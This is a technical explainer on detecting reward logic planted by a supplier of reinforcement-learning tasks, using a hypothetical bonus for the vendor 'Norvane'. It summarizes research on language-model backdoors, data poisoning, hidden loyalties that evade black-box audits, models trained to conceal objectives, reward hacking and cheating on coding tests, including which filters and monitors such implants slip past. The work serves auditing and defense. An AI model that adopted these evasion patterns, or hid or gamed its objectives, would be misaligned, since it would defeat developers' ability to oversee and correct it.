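As in the earlier Norvane calculation, the size of a bonus doesn't matter if the rollouts otherwise tie. The push on the model is strongest when only one rollout gets the bonus. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group succeed and one of them receives a bonus b. The mean reward is 1 + b/8, so the favored rollout is 7b/8 above the mean and the other seven are b/8 below it. The standard deviation is

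σ = √[((7b/8)² + 7(b/8)²) / 8] = b√7 / 8

and the favored rollout's advantage is

A = (7b/8) / (b√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

Each of the other rollouts gets −0.38, although all of them did the task correctly.

This is the largest advantage a rollout can have in a group of eight. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that the maximum in a group of G rollouts is √(G − 1). Training therefore pushes the model toward Norvane as strongly as it would toward the only correct answer among eight attempts.

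The tiny constant that code adds to the standard deviation matters only for extremely small bonuses. With a constant of one millionth, a bonus of 0.0001 still produces an advantage of about 2.57. Some programs divide by n − 1 instead of n when calculating the standard deviation, which lowers the maximum advantage for eight rollouts to about 2.47.

Experiments in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) support the algebra. Wang openly designed the training to give language-model agents a small extra reward for correctly predicting what they would see next while doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. Wang tested weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for this reward. All three agents became good at predicting but almost stopped completing tasks, with final success rates of 1% or less. The push on the model was about equally strong at all three weights. When Wang removed only the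 division by the standard deviation, the agent did as well as one trained without the extra reward.

Wang's case differs from the Norvane example in two ways. Wang's extra reward caused harm in groups where every attempt had failed, and it was available at every step of every task, while the Norvane bonus affects 40 of 2,000 tasks. The experiments confirm that reducing the size of a reward may not reduce its effect, but they don't show that a rare bonus would change a model.

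The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used training library describes a setting that turns off GRPO's division by the standard deviation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) recommends leaving out the division when answers receive detailed scores, because dividing can give rewards of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 about the same effect as 0, 0.5 and 1. Its method subtracts the mean and multiplies the result by six. A bonus of 0.05 for one rollout in eight would then earn an advantage of 0.26, a tenth of what it earns under standard GRPO.

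An auditor can account for all this by comparing advantages as well as scores. The auditor calculates each group's advantages separately from each grader's rewards, using the training run's formula. In a group where all eight orders are valid, every rollout has an advantage of zero under the independent grader, but one has an advantage of 2.65 under the supplier's grader. The group then goes to the top of the list of disagreements, even though the scores differ by only 0.05.

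This works well for graders that always return the same score for the same input. When the graders are language models, the division magnifies their random variation too, and large differences in advantage will appear everywhere. The auditor can instead average the raw score differences within each group of interest. If both graders' scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average difference over the 80 Norvane orders has a standard error of about 0.016. A bonus of 0.05 is then about 3.2 standard errors, which is enough when testing one feature but below the 3.9 needed when testing 1,000 groups. Scoring every order four times with each grader halves the standard error, so the same bonus is about 6.3 standard errors.

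Averaging doesn't remove a consistent difference in how two graders score style. The buyer's grader might mark down Norvane's invoices for their terse wording, while the supplier's might not. The vendor-swapping test can settle this, because if the extra 0.05 disappears when Norvane's name is removed, the invoices don't explain it.

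## What can the task set and the training record reveal?

An auditor can't use a second grader to detect a supplier who scores every attempt correctly but chooses tasks that favor Norvane. The tasks may reveal this bias, and so may the training record, which logs what the model did in each rollout and the score it earned. An auditor can study both without the grader's code, so they are especially useful when the scoring runs on the supplier's server.

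### Counting the right answers

Suppose 30 vendors compete in the 2,000 purchasing tasks and each makes the best offer about equally often. Norvane should then be the right choice in about 67 tasks, with a standard deviation of 8. If the supplier has rewritten another 40 tasks so that Norvane wins them too, the count is about 107, which is five standard deviations above the expected number.

Real vendors are less evenly matched, and one with low prices may legitimately win more often. The auditor can therefore also count how often each vendor makes the worst offer. A vendor that wins often and never makes the worst offer deserves a closer look. In coding tasks, the auditor could count how often the reference solutions use each software library or cloud service. These counts are easy to make, but nobody seems to have tested them on planted tasks, and the auditor still has to decide what to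 count.

### Filtering the prompts

Statistical filters look for unusual prompts, so a buyer can use them without knowing what the attacker wants. The main test of them against a dishonest grader is *Insider Training* (Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025), from LASR Labs, a research program in London. The researchers trained Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, with GRPO on 500 prompts. The official goal was concise answers, and a simple rule rewarded short ones. A second grader, a language model, covertly added up to one point for praising a target and subtracted up to one for criticizing it. The target was turkeys (the bird) in some runs and the United Kingdom in others. A third grader rewarded coherent writing.

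The researchers also replaced some of the prompts with ones that invited the model to mention the target, such as a question about the best brand of British shortbread. They then asked the trained model 50 questions, each offering a choice between the target and an alternative. The original model chose the target about 20% of the time, and the researchers counted 40% as a successful attack. Reaching that level with reinforcement learning took 125 poisoned prompts (25% of the total), while training by imitation needed 7,500 poisoned examples (75%).

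Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found that imitation needed fewer poisoned examples than reinforcement learning. The results probably differ because the LASR team removed every explicit reference to the target from its examples, so the model had to pick up the preference from indirect traces.

The attacks also lowered the trained models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points, although the researchers had aimed to preserve general ability. A developer might have noticed this drop.

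The team tried three filters, which examined the prompts before training but not the rewards:

- The model judge, GPT-5-mini, read up to 1,000 prompts together and listed suspicious themes. It then checked each prompt against the list.
- The word-frequency filter compared how often each word appeared in the suspect prompts and in a clean reference set. It removed any prompt containing a word that was unusually common in the suspect set.
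- The semantic filter turned each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It removed prompts that were consistently closer to other suspect prompts than to clean ones.

For comparison, the team also removed 10% of the prompts at random. The table gives the detection rate, followed by the false positive rate.

| Filter | Turkeys, 25% poisoned | UK, 25% poisoned | UK, 50% poisoned, prompts picked from existing data |
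|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 19% / 0% | 7% / 3% | 23% / 16% |
| Word frequency | 32% / 1% | 11% / 1% | 6% / 3% |
| Semantic | 68% / 1% | 6% / 0% | 11% / 0% |
| Random removal | 7% / 11% | 7% / 11% | 8% / 12% |

The semantic filter would have removed 85 of the 125 turkey prompts and about four clean ones, but only seven or eight of the 125 UK prompts. This is probably partly because the original data mentioned turkeys in 0.1% of samples and the UK in 2.2%, so extra British prompts stood out less. The turkey prompts were also more alike. An attacker who promotes something common, such as a large cloud provider, might be as hard to catch as the one who promoted the UK.

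The comparison with random removal casts doubt on whether filtering also weakened the attacks, as it seemed to. Removing prompts at random leaves the poisoned share almost unchanged, so it shouldn't protect the model. Yet in the first UK attack, the model chose the UK in 31% of comparisons after random removal, the same as after the word-frequency filter and less than the 37% after the semantic filter. The figure was 14% after the model judge, even though the judge had removed only 7% of the poisoned prompts. All training runs used the same random seed, and the researchers could not rule out that some attacks had failed by chance. The filters did better than random removal only against the turkey attack.

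A filter can also flag clean data because its subject is unfamiliar. Draganov and colleagues ran two of the filters on a clean set of harmful requests, the kind that developers use to teach a model to refuse. The word-frequency filter flagged 77.6% of them when set to flag 10% of clean prompts, and 11.2% when set to flag 5%. The semantic filter flagged only 13.6% at the 10% setting. Buyers often buy tasks in subjects they don't yet cover, so this problem would come up regularly.

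In this study the attacker was an insider who could edit both the prompts and the reward. A supplier who sells tasks together with their graders has the same control over that part of the training mix. The filters would probably do worse on the Norvane tasks, because the planted rule is in the grader and the prompts are ordinary requests for chairs. A word-frequency filter might flag "francs", but it would also flag a set of Swiss tasks with no planted rule.

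### What later studies add

In November, *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) raised a further problem for filters by showing that clean data can activate poisoned data. The researchers trained a model to imitate solutions that cheated on coding tests, each paired with an instruction that passing the grading script was the only goal. After training on these examples alone, the model gave harmful or hostile answers 7% of the time, about as often as before training. The researchers then mixed in clean examples with an ordinary instruction, so that the poisoned ones made up 20% of the total. The rate rose to 16% when the grading instruction was present and did not change when it was absent.

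Their explanation is that the model can't separate the trigger from the task using the poisoned examples alone, since the two always occur together. When clean examples of the same task are added, the model learns to link the behavior to the trigger instead of the task. A supplier's data could therefore look harmless when tested separately but teach the model the triggered behavior once the buyer adds its own clean data. These were small models trained by imitation, and the effect may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

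Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* still treats cheap, reliable filtering as an open research question.

An attacker can also poison a model before reinforcement learning begins. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, poisoned the examples that Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 imitated in an earlier stage of training, which taught them to consult an outside tool that the attacker controlled. After that stage, the attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. After ordinary reinforcement learning, with tasks and a reward that had not been tampered with, it succeeded 40–98% of the time on inputs like those in training and 13–30% of the time on new ones.

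The attacker can make the tool always return the right answer, so a model that calls it earns more reward than one that works alone. Reinforcement learning then makes the calls more common. The grader is not rigged, as in the attack by Guo and colleagues. During training, the tool's answers can also teach the model to prefer a brand, and that preference remains even when the model no longer calls the tool. If the brand were Norvane, the result would be much like that of the planted bonus.

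Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning often preserved, and sometimes strengthened, a backdoor that had survived earlier clean training (*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*).

### Why most alarms were false

Guardrail models did not flag Zhang's attack. Language-model auditors reached a precision of 4.5% even after repeated improvements to their instructions, or about 21 false alarms for every true detection.

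An auditor would find little evidence of the attack. The reinforcement learning tasks, the grader and the rewards are all genuine. A rollout in which the model calls the tool for help looks like good work, since the model receives a correct answer and completes the task. The only odd fact is who runs the tool, and the text of the rollout may not show that.

Precision also depends on how rare the poison is. If a share π of the items are poisoned, and the auditor has detection rate d and false positive rate f, then

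precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) gives some realistic rates for auditors, although they reviewed records of research projects rather than of training. After 90 minutes with a record, auditors at one cutoff caught 51% of the sabotaged records and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest ones. If half of all records were sabotaged, 62% of flags at those rates would be correct. If 2% were sabotaged, which is the share of implants among the Norvane tasks, only about 3% of flags would be correct. A very low share of correct flags can therefore result from rare sabotage as well as from weak auditing.

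Lowering the cutoff in that study raised detection to 82%, but the auditors then flagged 73% of the honest records. Reading records one at a time is a poor way to search for an implant. Counting how often a preference appears across thousands of rollouts can work better, because a preference that looks innocent in one order may be obvious when it recurs in 80 orders.

### What one developer looks for in its logs

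Developers already audit training records for accidental faults. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes how General Reasoning, an AI company, did this while training a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments. Every one to three days, the team extracted 10,000 to 100,000 rollouts and ran four kinds of checks.

The first looked for records that should be impossible, such as a rollout with two final results or a reward that wasn't a finite number. The second measured how often rollouts crashed. The third searched for suspicious actions, including attempts to read the grader's files or download a solution from a code-hosting site. The last examined the scores. The team investigated large clusters of rollouts with exactly the same score, which usually meant that a constant answer could earn points. It also reconstructed the three highest-scoring rollouts in each environment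 to see what the model had done.

Over the whole run, the team made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. Sixty environments revealed some form of the reference solution to the model. In one audit of a coding environment, 24 of 66 rollouts fetched the project or its official fix from GitHub. Those rollouts scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. All of these faults appear to have been accidents, so these results are evidence that log checks work at scale, but they don't provide a detection rate for implants.

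Two of the checks would work well on the Norvane bonus. A count of scores in the 16,000 rollouts would show 80 at 1.05, which the specification doesn't allow. Those 80 would also be the highest scores in the environment, so anyone who opened the top three rollouts would see three Norvane orders in Swiss francs. If the supplier had instead taken 0.05 off the other vendors' valid orders, the top rollouts would look normal, but 240 would score exactly 0.95. A search for suspicious actions would find nothing in either case, because buying chairs from Norvane isn't suspicious.

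### Testing scores against irrelevant features

When a grader gives partial credit, counting unusual scores is not enough, and the auditor has to test whether a feature that shouldn't matter predicts the score. The fairest comparison is between rollouts on the same task, since they share the same difficulty, budget and vendors:

1. Record the features of each rollout that the specification treats as irrelevant, such as the vendor, the wording of messages or the time of day.
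2. Within each task, subtract the average score of the rollouts without the feature from the average score of those with it.
3. Average these differences over all the tasks in a group, such as those with one currency.
4. Shuffle the feature labels among the rollouts of each task many times, and count how often chance alone produces a difference as large.

In a Swiss franc task where all eight orders are valid and two are from Norvane, the Norvane orders get the two highest scores. If the vendor didn't affect the score, this would happen in one such task out of 28, because there are 28 ways to choose two rollouts from eight. The chance of it happening in all 40 tasks would be about 1 in 10⁵⁸. Three tasks would be just enough to stand out among 1,000 tested groups, since the chance would be 1 in 21,952 and the corrected threshold is 1 in 20,000.

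A grader with no planted logic will also produce score differences between vendors. If Norvane is cheap, orders from it will exceed the budget less often and legitimately earn higher scores. This difference could easily be larger than 0.05 and hide the bonus. The auditor can reduce this problem by comparing only rollouts that met all the requirements, then confirm any remaining difference by replaying the same orders with the vendor's name changed.

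No one has published a test of this method on reward logic planted by a supplier. The closest experiment used a grader with a known, planted bias and tested whether software agents could discover it from the log.

### Watching what the model starts doing

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus of 0.5 to a language-model grader's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature: particular words, a particular format, a blessing or self-praise. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small model, in eight runs, one for each of these four planted biases on each of two prompt sets, which covered following instructions and health questions.

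The model learned the bias in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the other two, it perhaps produced the rewarded behavior too rarely to discover the bonus. It learned features sooner when they often accompanied good answers. A buyer's short pilot could therefore end before a planted preference becomes visible.

The researchers then gave detectors the training step, prompt, answer, score and rubric for each rollout, but not the separate bonus. Six detectors were agents that could search the log and run their own calculations. They compared early answers with late ones, looked for a feature that had become more common, and tried to find the step where it began to increase sharply. All six agents found a problem in every run. Two simpler monitors, which examined the model's reasoning one step at a time, each missed the problem in three of the six runs, and giving one of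 them the scores didn't help.

These are the best published results for finding a planted bias in a reward log, but the test was fairly easy. The bonus was ten times the size of Norvane's and applied to every prompt, with no trigger. All six runs contained a bias that the model had learned, so an agent that always raised an alarm would also have found all six. Some alarms may have been right by luck. One agent put the start of self-praise at step 158, about 300 steps earlier than Wang and colleagues' own measure did, so it may have been reacting to something else.

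An agent that compared whole training steps would probably miss a bonus limited to 2% of the tasks. Suppose the model initially buys from Norvane a quarter of the time, and the implant raises that to half, but only in the Swiss franc tasks that make up this 2%. Norvane's share over the whole package rises from 25% to 25.5%, which could easily be chance. The auditor needs to chart each supplier's share both overall and separately for each currency, language, template and delivery batch.

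A behavior that becomes more common only on one supplier's tasks deserves a closer look, but it often has an innocent explanation. For example, a model trained on spreadsheet tasks will open more spreadsheets. A model may also carry a planted preference into other suppliers' tasks. The behavior then becomes more common everywhere, and charts of its frequency by supplier no longer show where it came from.

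The advantages show where training rewarded the behavior. In the original example, the two Norvane orders in a group of eight each had an advantage of +1.73. On an honest supplier's tasks, the advantages of Norvane orders should average about zero unless Norvane made better offers. The auditor can therefore average the advantages of all rollouts that show the behavior, separately for each supplier, to see whose tasks reinforce it.

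Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026, begins to make this kind of calculation more rigorous by introducing a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to explain how misaligned behavior arises. Applying it to purchased tasks is so far only a proposal, as is comparing behavior between suppliers more generally.

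The same charts might have exposed Zhang's attack, since calls to one outside tool went from almost none to a large share of rollouts. An auditor would have to count calls by destination, because developers expect total tool use to rise as an agent improves. Zhang also recommends monitoring what models do during and after reinforcement learning. Some effects may appear only after training, in situations the training tasks never included, and finding those requires comparing trained models.

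## What does training with and without a supplier show?

A developer that distrusts a supplier can train the same model with and without the supplier's environments and compare how the two versions behave. This supplier ablation measures the result of tampering, so it could catch a biased simulator or a slanted choice of tasks as well as a planted line in a grader. The auditor doesn't need the supplier's code, but the method costs far more than the earlier checks because every comparison takes new training runs.

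The nearest published test removed tampered rollouts, though not a whole supplier. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model and added a bonus to some of the answers that contained the nonsense word "QZXBT". The model learned to produce that word when a prompt contained another nonsense word, "frobnitz". In an early version of the experiment, retraining without the boosted rollouts made the model do this less often, by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three repetitions. Leaving out an equal number of other rollouts had no effect. In one repetition, the model retrained without the boosted rollouts still gave the planted answer about 65% of the time, because Nautiyal had first taught it the association with ten written examples.

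Removing the source of a planted reward can therefore measurably weaken the behavior. But Nautiyal knew which rollouts to remove and which word to look for, information a buyer doesn't have.

### Setting up a fair comparison

An ablation has five steps:

1. Take one checkpoint from before the model trained on any of the supplier's environments, and start every run from it.
2. For the version without the supplier, replace the removed tasks with comparable ones from other sources.
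3. Give both versions the same number of rollouts and the same training settings.
4. Train each version several times with different random seeds, which determine such things as the order of the tasks and the wording that the model tries.
5. Test all the resulting models on the same new prompts and compare the two sets of results.

If the developer removes the supplier's tasks without replacing them, a lost skill can look like an implant. Suppose Norvane really is cheap, and the developer deletes the 2,000 purchasing tasks. The model trained on those tasks has learned to compare offers carefully, so it buys from Norvane more often than the other model, which compares offers badly. The developer sees a preference for Norvane that disappears when the supplier's tasks are removed, even though nobody planted it.

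The lost skill may extend beyond purchasing, because training in one environment changes a model's performance in others. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), training a 7-billion-parameter model on BabyAI, a simple simulated world, cut its score in a simulated web shop from 28.59 to 10.25. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), training in one price-haggling environment raised the model's score in another from 0.174 to 0.491. The largest gains of this kind were between environments with similar interactions, which gives a developer a rough way to choose replacements.

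The replacements should also resemble the removed tasks in their details. If no replacement used Swiss francs, the two versions of the model might handle Swiss invoices differently only because one was trained on them and the other wasn't. The replacements need to come from people with no connection to the suspect supplier. A contractor who wrote tasks for both companies could have planted the same rule in both sets, and the difference between the versions would disappear.

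A buyer with an independent grader can avoid most of these problems by training both versions on the same 2,000 tasks, one with the supplier's scores and the other with the independent grader's. Both get the same amount of practice, so a difference in behavior must come from the scoring or from chance. This design can't detect tampering with the simulator or the choice of tasks, because both versions share them. Honest disagreements between the graders, such as whether delivery charges count toward the budget, will also affect what the models learn.

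Leaving out one environment at a time during training is already an established way to measure skill. *LatentGym* (2026) used four games, including hangman and word ladders. It trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on three games at a time and tested each resulting model on the fourth. A developer searching for an implant would have to measure what the models choose as well as how well they perform.

### How many prompts and how many runs

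Suppose one model buys from a certain vendor 10% of the time and another does so 13% of the time. The number of test prompts needed for each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For 10% and 13%, n is about 1,770.

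Test prompts are easy to add, but more of them only describe the two models more precisely. Two models will differ even if they trained on identical data with different seeds, and no number of prompts can separate that difference from the supplier's effect.

Results can vary widely between training runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 when only the seed changed. *Why2Speak* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning three times with each of two reward objectives, and results varied more between runs than between objectives. One measured effect was positive under two seeds and negative under the third. In Nautiyal's main experiment, three runs with identical settings produced the planted answer in 100%, 40% and 70% of tests.

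If σ is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference the developer wants to detect, the number of runs needed for each version is roughly

k = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d² ≈ 15.7 σ² / d²

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of supervised training on a 35-billion-parameter model, estimates that detecting a difference of 6.3 percentage points would take about 11 runs of each version, and detecting 3.2 points about 40. Those figures fit a σ of around 5 points. At that σ, the formula gives about 44 runs of each version, or 88 in all, to tell 10% from 13%. With a σ of 1 point, it gives two runs of each.

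So the developer needs to know σ for the behavior in question, which can differ greatly between behaviors even in the same models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the model reasoned entirely in Greek under all three seeds, as intended, but the share of answers missing the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. The paper recommends measuring the variation between seeds before starting any ablations.

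Comparing only a few training runs can't settle much. Suppose a developer trains three models of each version, and all three from the supplier's version buy from Norvane more often than any of the others. There are 20 ways to choose three models out of six, so chance alone would produce this result one time in 20. A developer who compared 50 behaviors would expect two or three such results even with no implant. With four models of each version, the probability of such a result by chance falls to one in 70.

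### When the trigger is rare

These calculations assume that the test prompts bring out the behavior. If the trigger appears in a share q of the prompts and changes the behavior by e when it does, the average difference between the versions is only

d = q × e

Suppose, as before, that the implant raises Norvane's share of orders from a quarter to half, but only in the 2% of prompts with Swiss franc invoices. Then q is 0.02, e is 0.25 and the average difference is half a percentage point.

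| Test prompts | Rates to tell apart | Prompts needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchasing tasks, 2% in Swiss francs | 25% and 25.5% | about 118,500 |
| Swiss franc tasks only | 25% and 50% | 55 |

The number of runs required is a worse obstacle. If σ were 5 points, detecting a difference of half a point would take almost 1,600 runs of each version. Nobody will do that many, so an ablation that compares only overall averages will miss the Norvane bonus.

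On the Swiss franc tasks alone, the difference is 25 points, and a few runs would be enough if σ were 5 points there too. But σ could be much higher, because models may learn the planted behavior in some runs and not in others. If the models with the implant varied as much as Nautiyal's three and the clean models didn't vary at all, the developer would need about 11 runs of each version.

The developer can make a rare trigger easier to detect, without knowing what it is, by making rare conditions common in the test set. Suppose the test set covers 12 currencies equally and the auditor checks 1,000 groups of prompts for differences. Allowing for that many comparisons raises the requirement to about 170 prompts per currency, or roughly 2,000 prompts per model. If Swiss francs kept their original 2% share, the same check would take about 8,400. The test set still has to include the trigger,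 so this won't help if the bonus depends on something nobody thought to vary.

### Looking for a behavior without knowing its trigger

Auditors have tried to find hidden behavior in finished models under controlled conditions. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) trained Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage users with extreme views to commit violence or sabotage that would benefit a particular politician. All three models did this in about 70% of the test conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 2.5% of those where the user wasn't an extremist or favored a different politician.

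The auditors could send prompts to the models but could not look inside them. They used five techniques, such as asking direct questions, writing the start of the model's answer, and letting the model write the user's side of the conversation. They detected nothing when they knew only that a secret loyalty might exist, or when they knew what kind of conversation would trigger it but not which politician it favored. Once they knew the politician, the highest success rate across the three models was 17%, from asking the 7-billion-parameter model direct questions.

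Lamerton and Roger then diluted the poisoned training data with ordinary conversations. They kept the number of times the model saw a poisoned example at about 48,000.

| Poisoned share of the data | Behavior when the conditions were met | Best detection rate, politician known | Poisoned transcripts among those a monitor rated most worrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 3% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3% | 3 of 5 |
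| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0% | 1 of 3 |

The behavior hardly weakened when the share of poisoned examples fell to a quarter of its starting value. This adds some support to the idea that their number matters more than their share, although the models learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

For the last column, Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random training transcripts from each mix and rated how worrying they were. In the 3.125% mix, about three of the 100 would have been poisoned, so one hit is useful. But the poisoned transcripts openly encouraged political violence, and the Norvane orders would give a monitor no such clue.

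One result shows why an auditor needs a clean model for comparison. The researchers also used Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing agent, and told it both the politician and the trigger. Human readers found the behavior in 40–50% of its conversations with the trained models and in 70% of those with the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, which would often help an extremist with almost anything. An auditor who had only the untrained model would have wrongly concluded that it was loyal to the politician.

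Substituting other names can also help identify the target. When the auditors knew the full conditions, the five techniques brought out the behavior in 18% of attempts for the real politician and 4–8% for four other politicians. An auditor could substitute vendor names in the same way, but testing every combination of 12 currencies and 30 vendors with 20 conversations each would take 7,200 conversations per model.

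Auditors with more access did better in an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Four teams looked for a language model's hidden objective, which was to exploit the flaws of reward models. According to *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), the model's makers had taught it 52 false beliefs about what raises reward models' scores, such as chocolate in recipes, and had then trained it to conceal them. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. The successful teams searched the data, tried to provoke the model, and used sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret.

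A developer auditing its own model has the same access as the successful teams, but one game with one model can't show how much each kind of access contributed. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested more cases in *AuditBench*, a newer benchmark. They trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They had a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent investigate each model, and counted a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

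With ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had a second model write varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for analyzing the model's internals did worse than the best prompting tools. The hardest group of models had learned their behavior from example conversations and then received further training that penalized confessions. The average success rate on this group was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

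None of the 56 models had learned its behavior through reinforcement learning. The models that were easiest to investigate had been trained on documents describing their own behavior. A model that learns from planted reward gets no such description, so it is probably more like the ones that were harder to investigate. However, nobody would have trained it to resist questions, and investigators stronger than Haiku 4.5 now exist.

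### Comparing two models directly

An ablation gives the auditor two models whose training differs mainly in whether it included one supplier's tasks. Comparing the models directly, which researchers call model diffing, might reveal a difference that no test prompt was designed to find.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 specially trained models with their originals. They ran each pair on random web text and averaged the difference in activations (the numbers a network computes internally) over the first few tokens (words or parts of words). They translated this average into related words, and also added it back into the trained model to exaggerate the effects of training. When they did this to a model trained on false facts about baking, it brought up cakes and recipes in answers to unrelated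 questions.

An agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general training subject of 91% of the models. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. But each of these models had trained on a single subject. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. The Norvane bonus would affect a few dozen tasks in a varied mix, so its trace would presumably be much fainter.

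*Diff Mining* copes better with dilution. For each possible next token v after a text x, the method subtracts one model's raw score from the other's:

Δᵥ(x) = ℓᵥ(x, trained model) − ℓᵥ(x, original model)

The method records the 100 tokens that gained most at each of 30 positions in 1,000 texts, then counts which tokens appear most often. Kocher and colleagues applied it to an open copy of the model from the auditing game. The most frequent tokens, including "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "aluminum", pointed to about a third of the 52 false beliefs. The other tokens on the list can depend on the text. Spanish passages revealed a belief about color words in Spanish answers, and arithmetic problems revealed one about writing probabilities as odds.

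For the Norvane tasks, an auditor would give purchase requests in many currencies to the model trained with the supplier and the model trained without it, then compare their scores. If the probability of choosing Norvane rose from 25% to 50%, its odds would rise from 1:3 to 1:1, and the score for "Norvane" would increase by ln 3, or about 1.1, relative to the alternatives. The auditor can read this increase directly from the scores, without counting purchases over many attempts. The auditor should also compare two models trained the same way except for the seed, to see how large a difference chance produces.

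A buyer can start with simple methods, because more elaborate ones haven't clearly beaten them. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) presents a method that learns a shared set of internal features for each pair of models. On 10 specially trained models, it did better than methods based on sparse autoencoders but only matched the other methods tested. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) found that asking a language model to describe how two models behave differently worked about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

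Finding that a feature changed doesn't establish what changed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the difficulty of determining even whether a feature came from later training. Attributing it to one supplier is harder still. Repeated runs of both versions would help, since a feature that appears in every run with the supplier and in none without it is unlikely to be caused by the random seed.

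### Cheaper substitutes

Several shortcuts could reduce the number of full training runs, although the experiments that support them did not involve implants from a supplier.

The simplest option is to run the ablation on a smaller model. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes in training data affected models of 57 million and 760 million parameters similarly, even though the small ones used 175 times less computing power. The study measured how well the models predicted text and did not test learning from rewards. The poisoning experiments by Boisvert and colleagues suggest caution, since an amount of poison that almost always worked on larger models worked only about half the time on a 3-billion-parameter one. If a small model picks up the preference for Norvane, the developer has good reason to investigate, but the large model might still pick it up even if the small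 one doesn't.

A developer with many suppliers can also remove them in groups. Suppose a trained model has an unexplained preference for Norvane, and one of 16 suppliers caused it. At four runs per version, removing each supplier separately takes 68 runs, which covers 16 versions plus the full mix. The developer can instead remove eight suppliers, see whether the preference disappears, and keep halving the suspect group. This takes four versions plus the full mix, or 20 runs. But each round depends on the one before, so if each is right 80% of the time, the chance that all four are right is only 41%.

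A developer could use those 20 runs better by leaving out a different random half of the suppliers each time, arranged so that every supplier is present in ten runs and absent from ten. Each run then provides evidence about all 16 suppliers. Suppose all ten models trained on a given supplier's tasks bought from Norvane more often than all ten trained without them. Chance would be a very poor explanation, because only one of the 184,756 ways to divide 20 runs into two groups of ten gives that result. But replacing half of a training mix with comparable tasks would be difficult. And if two suppliers' tasks carried the same implant, perhaps through a shared contractor, removing one supplier might leave the preference in place.

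Estimating the influence of individual rollouts would avoid retraining. The usual methods take the gradient of each rollout, which is the direction and size of the change it makes to the weights, and compare it with the change that would make the suspect behavior more likely. Nautiyal tested several of these methods on the planted nonsense word. They found the boosted rollouts more than four times as often as chance, but ranking training steps by gradient size alone, without reference to the behavior, did as well or better in two of three runs.

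GRPO explains much of this. The planted bonus made rewards unequal in groups where they would otherwise have been equal, so the steps with bonuses had larger gradients. The methods had mostly found the steps in which the model learned anything, and could not reliably pick out the boosted rollouts within those steps. When Nautiyal scored rollouts one by one, just generating new answers from the same model could reverse the result. Comparing only the gradients of the planted word worked in all three runs, but an auditor would have to know the word first.

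Gradient routing instead prepares for the ablation during training, by confining what the model learns from chosen data to a removable part of the network. In October, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it against reward hacking (*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*). They added two small sets of neurons throughout the network, one to keep and one to discard. When a monitor flagged a rollout as cheating, training updated only the discard set. For all other rollouts, it updated both. After training, the researchers deleted the discard set.

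In the main test, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles and could cheat in three ways, but the monitor detected only one of them. Penalizing flagged rollouts led the model to use a different cheat in about 26% of attempts. With gradient routing, the model cheated often during training, but almost never after the researchers deleted the extra neurons. It also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

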